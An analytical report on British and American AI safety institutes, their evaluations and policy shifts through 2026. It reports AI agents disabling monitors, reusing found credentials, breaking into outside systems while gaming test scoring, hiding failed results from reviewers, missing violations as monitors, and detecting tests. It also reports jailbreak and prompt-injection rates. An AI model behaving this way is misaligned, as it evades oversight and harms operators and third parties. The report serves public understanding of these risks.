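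Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. The two philosophers reject these payoffs because they leave out how much racing adds to the chance of war, misuse and loss of control. A country that counted those dangers might prefer to hold back as long as its rival did too, and it would then make sense to look for a way to verify that the rival was holding back.

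### Keeping the hazard in the language of security

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published a month after the Paris summit, tries to make the case against racing in terms that a defence ministry would accept. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper argues that governments should view AI through "a national security lens" and lists three threats: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control.

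The main idea of *Superintelligence Strategy* is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. Suppose one country makes an all-out attempt to build superintelligence first. If it loses control of the system, every other country is in danger. If it keeps control, its rivals may be at its mercy. Either way, the rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on its training and, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. Because each country knows this, none dares to try. The paper argues that this already describes relations between the leading AI powers. It recommends that governments make deterrence more stable by agreeing on steps of escalation, allowing some transparency about data centres, and building them far from cities.

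The paper also recommends tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and making more chips in the United States. Much of this resembles the AI Action Plan, which the White House published four months later. But dominance is the White House's goal, whereas under MAIM a bid for "unilateral AI dominance" provokes an attack. The paper also keeps the central claim of the hazard frame, since it treats an uncontrolled American system as a threat to everyone, Americans included.

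Critics have mostly attacked the comparison with nuclear weapons. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in April 2025 that mutual sabotage "probably won't work", and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out changes that MAIM would need before it could deter anyone. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that cyberattacks would stop a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless, though they think a government might take the risk if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

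Deterrence also needs a line that both sides can see, and gradual improvements to a model inside a building are much harder to see than a missile launch. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept this difficulty and list defining escalation thresholds among their "wicked" problems. One of their own historical examples also counts against them, because the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China got the bomb.

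If these critics are right, governments following MAIM might ignore a dangerous project because they could not agree on when to act, or they might start a war over a harmless one. The proposal to treat loss of control as a security threat does not depend on MAIM, however, and Kyle had already treated it as one in Munich without threatening any data centres.

### What the word "security" permits

The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in 1998. In their view, an issue becomes a security issue when someone persuades an audience that it threatens the survival of something they value, and that the threat justifies extraordinary measures. Officials can then do things that would otherwise meet resistance, such as keeping evidence secret, bypassing normal debate or restricting trade. The theory applies whether the threat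 is real or invented.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, applied the theory to official AI policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China by computing which terms tend to occur within about fifteen words of each other. In the American texts, "safety" was most closely linked to "robustness" and "reliability", and in the European ones to "health". Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and it was most closely linked to "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things. The results cannot show what changed when Trump took office, because the study pooled texts from 2023 to 2025, including Biden's order. But the results do suggest that "safety" in American policy already had more to do with engineering than with survival.

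*High vs. Low AGI*, an October 2025 paper on when attempts to securitise advanced AI succeed, argues that a government makes its own security claims easier to believe if it moves its most advanced work into classified programmes. People who use a chatbot at work can compare an official's warnings with their own experience, which makes them harder to persuade, but they have no such experience of a secret military system.

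By this theory, the people who fear catastrophe were securitising AI at Bletchley, well before Vance spoke in Paris. The main change in 2025 was from a danger that everyone shared to one posed by adversaries, which gives rivals a reason to hide information that they would have reason to exchange if the danger were shared.

Rendall and his co-authors fear that racing will encourage secrecy and so prevent proper public debate about the risks. There is already some basis for this worry, since Kyle said that Britain would share its findings on foreign models with allies but not discuss them in public. Lutnick's complaint about the "guise" of national security also resembles the warnings of securitisation scholars, though he made it from the opposite side.

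Secrecy also has advantages. It can keep recipes for biological weapons from terrorists, and in the 2013 model, teams take fewer risks when they cannot see how close their rivals are. But Armstrong and his co-authors add that secrecy can damage the trust rivals need to reach an agreement. Ideally, a government would hide how capable its best models are and publish how dangerous they are. In cybersecurity this is nearly impossible, because a test of how well a model breaks into computers measures both its capability and its danger.

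## Whether the institutes' work changed

In 2024 the British and American institutes worked so closely that they tested the same model together, but their work has diverged since their names changed in 2025. AISI, the British institute, has dropped bias but otherwise tests much the same dangers as before, in at least as many models. It publishes more than it used to, including tests of how well models break into computer networks. CAISI, its American counterpart, has gained early access to more companies' models but has largely stopped publishing its evaluations, and it tells the public less about American models than the old institute did.

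### AISI's trends report

AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, which ended in November 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the total as more than 30 by December 2025, so it tested about as many new models in the year of the renaming as in the year before. AISI's new director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more frontier systems "than ever before" (Beaumont, 2025). That is true of the running total, but these figures don't show that the pace increased.

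The trends report covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI's staff gave the models automatically marked questions, asked them to write laboratory instructions, and gave them tasks in simulated computer networks. Experts tried to bypass the models' safeguards, and volunteers attempted tasks with and without a model's help. The testers normally ran each task ten times per model, then plotted the best score any model had reached by each date.

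| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% solved, late 2023 | 50% solved, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Under 5% solved, late 2023 | Over 40% solved, mid-2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below experts with doctorates, 2022 | Up to 60% above them, 2025 |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60% success, summer 2025 |
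| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a system released six months later |

The biology scores are relative to those of experts with doctorates, who got 38% on AISI's set of more than 280 questions. A model that beats them by 60% therefore scores about 61%.

AISI also tested whether this knowledge helps non-experts, by asking them to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This test is closer to what governments fear than a quiz is, because it measures what a person can do with the model. Writing instructions is easier than carrying them out, but AISI also reports that in its internal studies novices with a model's help could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

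Most of these tests continue earlier work. AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2024, and the founders had included self-replication on their list in 2023.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) left the names of models and companies out of its Frontier AI Trends Report because it wanted to show trends, not compare developers. Readers learn that experts took seven hours to get past one system's safeguards and ten minutes to get past another's, but not which systems these were. The institutes had been more open about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report still made AISI's findings much more public overall, because AISI had previously shared them mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

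### Subjects that grew, shrank or closed

Bias is the subject AISI most clearly dropped. Neither the trends report nor Beaumont's review contains any measurement of whether models treat people differently by race or sex. How much work AISI gave up is less certain, because it may only have planned some of that work.

Kyle promised that the work "won't change", but Beaumont described the same event as a shift to "a clearer, more focused remit", which seems to imply a change.

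Research on other social harms continued on a large scale. AISI's study of political persuasion had more than 76,000 participants and appeared in the journal *Science*. Larger models changed people's views more, and the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In a separate survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users had asked about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. AISI's researchers then ran trials comparing chatbots with ordinary internet searches and found that both increased people's belief in accurate information by almost the same amount.

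The study of whether chatbots spread false beliefs is surprising, because Fortune had reported that Kyle excluded disinformation from AISI's remit. Timing may partly explain this, since the election took place seven months before the renaming and some of the research probably began under the old remit. But AISI also started new work on AI's effects on society. Late in 2025 it agreed with Google DeepMind to study how AI affects users' emotions and the economy, among other subjects. It had also surveyed 2,028 people in Britain and found that a third had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year. The chapter reporting the survey is still titled "Societal impacts".

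AISI expanded its tests of safeguards. Its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse uncovered dozens of weaknesses, Beaumont wrote, and a project with the security company Gray Swan found 62,000 in AI agents. AISI and Anthropic ran what he called the largest study so far of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. AISI also expanded its tests of alignment.

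It is too early to judge the work on crime that Kyle added. Neither the trends report nor Beaumont's list of ten achievements includes any results from the criminal misuse team. Work with the Home Office on child abuse may well have to stay confidential, so the lack of results in these documents does not show that the team is idle.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's best-known work of 2026 uses cyber ranges, which are networks of computers built to be attacked. A range is a harder test than a set of separate puzzles because the model has to find its own way from one computer to the next, and one mistake can end the attack. In the trends report, models often completed the easiest of the first three stages of one nine-stage range, but seldom the other two.

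A year later, models were getting through whole networks:

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a small company network | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
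| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

According to gentic.news, The Last Ones requires 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed it too. A second gentic.news article reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, which describes a later round of tests, gives three of ten.

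The Last Ones had weak defences, and AISI had deliberately left a way in. AISI therefore spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Zero Energy followed many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies and had no planted weakness. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said that he and his colleagues "expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

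GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to break in, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models pass the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability.

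The result has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the public versions would perform differently. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the test does not show that anyone with the public model can break into a real company. The test does show roughly what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. This is a realistic possibility, since AISI had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

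The test also shows how AISI now works with companies. Its staff had a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, days before OpenAI released the model, and published the results on 1 December. The arrangement was much the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but the tests are now far harder, and AISI named the models. The NCSC used the publication of the results to tell organisations to reassess their defences.

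AISI cannot measure how much stronger the next model is with a test that the current one passes every time. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, and both Astra models completed it when AISI first used it. The institute will need to build new ranges faster than it has been. It has not yet tested the best models from other companies on Zero Energy, but expects to.

### Staff and money

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which would put AISI's at roughly $80 million. AISI has the larger budget even though most of the models it tests come from American companies.

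These figures show the gap between the two institutes in 2026, but not whether either grew after it was renamed. The £100 million that ministers initially gave AISI was not an annual budget, so it can't be compared with the later figure. AISI had just over 30 technical staff in spring 2024. Beaumont wrote that the team grew in 2025 but did not say by how much. ABC News reports that the American centre has lost staff and describes it as "tiny".

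A testing body's budget limits what it can do, whatever its assigned duties. A question-and-answer test costs little to repeat on a new model, but building a realistic test network or studying novices at work in a laboratory takes months of specialists' time. With $10 million, CAISI has to choose carefully among these tests or rely on the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies for the expensive ones.

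### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI's published evaluations have mostly concerned Chinese models, as the AI Action Plan had asked. On 30 September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Its staff used 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

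- The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model matched the best DeepSeek model's performance at a cost that was 35% lower on average.
- DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards. The American models obeyed 8%.
- AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In simulations, they sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords.
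- The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The finding about agents is a good reason for a company to be cautious about giving a DeepSeek model access to its email, and a newspaper or school would want to know about the political slant. But CAISI had tested only one Chinese developer, which is too little evidence to judge foreign AI in general. The cost comparison is also narrow because it depends on a single American model.

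DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a skilled criminal could remove even strong safeguards. The weak safeguards reflected in the 94% figure therefore matter most to ordinary businesses that run the models without modifying them.

In 2024 the old institute at NIST reported that testers could usually get past the safeguards of an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those tests differed from the ones in the DeepSeek evaluation, so the numbers can't be compared directly. Still, a reader of the DeepSeek evaluation could easily conclude that weak safeguards were a problem specific to Chinese models.

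### How far behind DeepSeek was

CAISI's second DeepSeek study is narrower and more careful. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* concludes that the model was about eight months behind the best American models, although it was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested.

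To get a single score for each model, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

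The size of the lag depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. It came close to GPT-5.5 on CAISI's mathematics tests and on a well-known set of science questions, where it scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96%. The gap was widest on tests CAISI had developed, including a test of hacking skills (32% against 71%) and a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language (44% against 78%).

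DeepSeek may have trained its model to do well on famous public tests, in which case a private test would be fairer. Or CAISI's tests may favor American models. To reduce that risk, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly. However, outsiders cannot repeat a private test, so they cannot fully check the eight-month figure.

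CAISI also found that V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of the seven benchmarks where it could compare costs. It had found the opposite for DeepSeek's models in 2025. A government seeking AI dominance would not have wanted the new result, so CAISI's decision to publish it is the best evidence that in May 2026 its scientists could still report what they found. But the study covers only ability and cost. It does not cover safeguards or test whether V4 could help with biological or chemical weapons.

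### Agreements with five companies

A few days later, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. CAISI now had agreements with five developers, up from two under the old institute.

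This is the clearest way the American institute's work grew. The action plan had already asked for such tests, so Axios exaggerated a little in calling this "a sharp change" from the White House's earlier preference for innovation without guardrails. More companies had now agreed to the tests, although they remained free to withdraw.

By one count, CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations. This figure is not comparable with AISI's total of more than 30 models, since testers can evaluate one model several times. It also gives little information about what CAISI tested. The few published evaluations that the Wilson Center named in its audit were all of Chinese models. If the count is right, CAISI has left most of its evaluations unpublished, presumably including those of American models.

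There are good reasons to withhold findings. A company will hesitate to hand over an unreleased model if the testers may reveal its features to competitors, and a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help criminals. Neither reason requires testers to withhold everything after the release, as AISI showed by publishing its success rates for both Astra models.

### The order to stop publishing

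On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Trump had signed the order a week earlier. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's account. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

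Officials worried that people could use models such as Claude Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They had also chosen other parts of the government to lead cyber tests, and some in the administration complained that a new group would repeat CAISI's work. The pause may therefore have had as much to do with who was in charge as with secrecy. Both explanations rest on unnamed sources.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, protested on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. Budd (2026) agreed that the government had to protect critical infrastructure and that the NSA's expertise was essential, but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones and where DeepSeek's were insecure.

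Budd thus defended publication as a way to win the race. His press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), presents it as a way to keep America's "competitive edge". He did not argue that Americans have a right to know how dangerous American models are. His approach was probably a good way to persuade the two officials he was writing to, but they could have addressed much of his argument by publishing only on Chinese models.

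Members of Congress asked more questions in August. By then OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so the pressure for a stronger CAISI came from the industry as well as its critics.

The halt applied to reports on particular models, and NIST continued some other public work. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in July another division of the agency announced a new programme to test AI systems on data their developers have not seen. In November the renamed CAISI was consulting on draft guidance on how to run tests. But on 8 November ABC News was still reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research, five months after the start of a halt that officials had described as a pause.

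### Reporting to the White House

The centre had also gone through several leaders. In April 2026 officials hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, as director and reportedly pushed him out after four days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned in July. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

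On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that an unnamed White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where decisions were made. An unnamed Commerce official gave a different account, saying that Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. That would mean they had a say in it before the order to stop publishing.

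In November, the Associated Press quoted two former officials as saying that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that the White House might politicise the centre's findings, or alter or soften them to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

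The critics' fear is reasonable, but CAISI was never independent as a court is. It belongs to the Commerce Department, led by Howard Lutnick, whom the president can dismiss at will and who told it in 2025 to represent American interests abroad. Being part of NIST gave it a staff of scientists and a parent institution with a reputation for publishing its methods. A White House official can act on a worrying result sooner than a Commerce Department laboratory could. The official can also suppress it more easily, and an informal arrangement leaves less of a record of who decided what.

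None of these reports describes a case in which anyone changed a finding, but the public can no longer check. Readers in May could see that CAISI had published a result that was awkward for American companies, but in November they had no new evaluation to judge by. The halt in publication makes the dispute over independence much harder to resolve.

### Two different answers

The claim that only the name changed is largely correct for Britain's testing. AISI kept its main subjects, tested new models at about the same rate, still had access to at least some of them before release and published more of what it found. It also continued its research on persuasion and emotional dependence, though critics of the renaming had reason in February 2025 to doubt that it would. The exception is bias. That change is a loss for anyone who wants the government to know whether the leading models treat women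 and men alike, even if AISI had not yet done much of that work.

In the United States, the claim was more defensible at the end of 2025 than it is now. CAISI was still testing for cyber risks, and it had added an emphasis on Chinese models without dropping its earlier subjects. By late 2026 it had access to more American developers than the old institute ever had, so its testing may have become stronger. But its public role shifted from telling people about the weaknesses of an American model to mainly telling them about the weaknesses of Chinese ones, and then officials told it to stop. That last change came a year after the renaming and had little to do with the name.

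A few figures would make both answers much firmer:

- **A list of models tested.** It should give the subjects and dates of each test, and whether the test came before release. AISI says only that it sometimes had access before release.
- **Staff by research area.** Besides tracing AISI's researchers on social harms, these figures would show how many of CAISSI's people work on biology, cyber or foreign models.
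- **Annual spending since 2023.** A single year's budget cannot show whether a government's commitment grew or shrank.
- **The finished reports that CAISSI has held back.** Where a whole report would be too dangerous to release, the centre could publish its title, date and length.

The most useful evidence in the dispute over independence would be drafts of a few evaluations from before and after the White House saw them. Congress could ask to read these in private. If the conclusions did not change, the critics would have much less to fear from the new arrangement, but a pattern of milder conclusions about American models in the later drafts would prove them right.

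## Whether governments still plan for loss of control

Most of the tests the two institutes have published measure what a person could do with a model. Loss of control can happen without a hostile actor, so it is the hazard that fits least easily under "security".

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to move its customer records to new computers, and a manager tells it to finish by Monday. A monitoring program keeps pausing the work, so the agent switches the program off. When an engineer revokes the agent's password, it uses another one it found in the files. Nobody has attacked the bank. A security officer would usually ask who got in and how to keep them out, but the bank gave this agent access on purpose. Neither better protection for the model's weights nor export controls on chips would have helped. The bank needed to know beforehand whether the agent would let people stop it, and only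 testing the model could have shown that.

A government can still treat loss of control as a security matter, as Kyle did in Munich, but officials planning for "security" can easily leave it out.

### British texts before the incidents

Ten days after Munich, Kyle gave MPs a milder warning about the models themselves, which he attributed to Bengio's International AI Safety Report (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He added that Britain must not ignore such risks.

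By the spring of 2026 ministers were writing mainly about criminals. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders about misuse, saying that serious attacks used to depend on a few highly skilled people and that new models could now do some of that work. Soon afterwards an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, given scientists' warnings that advanced AI could threaten human existence. According to Westminster Brief, the minister answered that existing regulations apply to AI "at the point of use" and that a new act gave ministers powers over chatbots. Such rules can deal with a chatbot that harms a customer, but they do little about a system that misbehaves in its developer's laboratory before it is sold.

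### Memorandum 11

In June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on AI and national security with his own. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) fairly describes this as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed first. But the memorandum also requires all the AI that these agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and tells them to give priority to research on those qualities.

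He defined controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it when necessary. Steerability means shaping a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues the objectives people give it. A system that was neither controllable nor steerable would be out of control in almost exactly the sense that worried governments at Bletchley, although the phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the memorandum.

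However, the requirement covers only the systems that national security agencies use, not an agent that a company is still testing or a model on sale to the public. Trump was also worried about control by other people, and told the agencies to make sure that no company or adversary could disable an AI system that troops depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. An army has good reason to want this, since a supplier should not be able to switch off its equipment in a war. But a developer that discovered its model was deceiving military users could not then withdraw it on its own authority.

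The memorandum also defines "AI security" as protecting AI systems, which does not include protecting people from them. Its definition of "AI incident response" covers systems that perform worse or lose data. That might not include an agent that broke into a stranger's computers to finish its task, because the agent may have performed no worse than usual and lost no data.

Trump's rescission of Biden's memorandum also ended its instruction to test whether frontier models could carry out malicious behaviour on their own. He ordered a classified annex, due within 90 days, which may cover the subject.

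### The Alignment Project

AISI has continued to fund research on loss of control. In July 2025, five months after Kyle renamed it, the institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million. The project's partners included the Canadian AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and two British public research funders. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon offered computing time. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the fund reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI chose 60 projects in eight countries for the first round.

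The researchers study how people can supervise a system that understands a task better than they do, whether a model that behaves well in training will keep doing so afterwards, and how testers could detect that it is hiding its abilities. Some also work on AI control. AISI invited mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, as well as computer scientists, to apply.

This is the best evidence that Britain kept planning for loss of control after the renaming, because none of these questions depends on a criminal or a foreign state. In their latest Budget, ministers added £500 million for a package of frontier AI tests, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Even a small share of that would exceed the Alignment Project's modest total funding.

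In its main policy texts, the United States commits to research but creates no comparable fund. The action plan proposed a programme on interpretability and control without giving a sum, and Trump made the related work in Memorandum 11 "subject to the availability of appropriations". The nearest American precedent is a $20 million programme to design learning systems with safety guarantees, which the National Science Foundation and the charity Open Philanthropy announced in 2023.

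### Agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their limits and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 agents had taken part. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

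A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In October, Anthropic reported that some of its own agents had exploited flaws in government websites. *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (Dhar and Sedoc, 2026) describes this exploitation as illegal.

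Loss of control means that a system does things its operators did not intend and that they cannot correct or stop it. These agents met the first condition. They met the second less clearly, because OpenAI and Anthropic remained in charge of their models. But nobody can stop an agent without noticing what it is doing, and the Australian government went about three months without knowing.

### What officials said afterwards

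In Britain, the first official questions came from Parliament. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the Hugging Face incident meant for the country's "AI safety framework" and how confident ministers were that developers tested their systems well enough before release. She also asked what the government had discussed with companies about AI systems that bypass safety controls.

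That month Burnham had to answer a more alarming claim. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", a phrase broad enough to cover a stolen database as well as human extinction.

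Other governments addressed loss of control more directly. On 21 September leaders from 20 countries, including Albanese, and the European Commission jointly issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). They wrote that AI systems had recently been "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", and that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". On 9 November six governments signed another declaration in Paris with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) names "loss of control" among the risks that a common system of evaluation should cover. Neither the British nor the American government was among the first signatories of either statement, though both statements remained open to new signatories.

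The White House's AI task force met formally for the first time on 15 October and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists three subjects for the report: cyber risks and the protection of critical infrastructure; biological risks and dual-use technology; and "model control and accountability". The last could mean keeping models under human control or deciding who may have them.

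Burnham changed his language on 30 November, in front of a committee of senior MPs. One of them, Liam Byrne, said that companies were starting to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop", which created "a new risk of loss of control". According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister agreed that "humans have to remain in control of this technology". He proposed four principles for an agreement among the G20 countries, which Britain will chair in 2027. The first is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene. Trump defines controllability in nearly the same way, but Burnham wanted the principle to apply to every developer in the world.

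| Text | Date | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle's speech in Munich | February 2025 | Named |
| Press release on AISI's new name | February 2025 | Absent |
| Lutnick's duties for CAISI, which CAISSI kept | June 2025 | Absent |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Implied by research on "AI control" |
| Memorandum 11 | June 2026 | Implied by "steerable, and controllable" |
| White House task force's request for a report | October 2026 | Possibly implied by "model control" |
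| Burnham's statement | November 2026 | Named as a loss of human control over AI that builds itself |

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

Burnham took much of his argument from a letter of 29 November by AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, which he published the next day. The directors were mainly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human involvement.

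Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes the letter at length. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there are "no known methods" to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Companies are also handing more of their research to AI. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The directors argued that if this continues, development could speed up while people become less able to monitor the systems doing it. They concluded that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but said that they remained "highly uncertain".

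The news coverage lost some of that caution. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes to the letter the view that self-improvement without humans "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those are Burnham's own words, spoken between two quotations. The passage he had just read out describes how far the process will go as "highly uncertain".

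Some of AISI's evidence is about capability, which shows how much damage an uncontrolled agent could do but not how likely it is to disobey. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but that by February 2026 the doubling time was under five months. Annual growth therefore rose from almost threefold to more than fivefold.

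AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra bear more directly on control. As Faisal reports them, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them. That rose to 51% when it could also read a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The extra information made the checks worse, which is a problem for developers who hope to have AI systems check one another. The model also suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

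### A restored frame or ordinary breaches

One can read the events of 2026 as a return to the hazard frame. Loss of control was a forecast at Bletchley, but by September 2026 heads of government could point to American companies' AI systems that had broken into real computers without a criminal or foreign state directing them. Burnham's call for all countries to keep AI under human control would have fitted easily into the Bletchley Declaration, and he praised Sunak for founding AISI.

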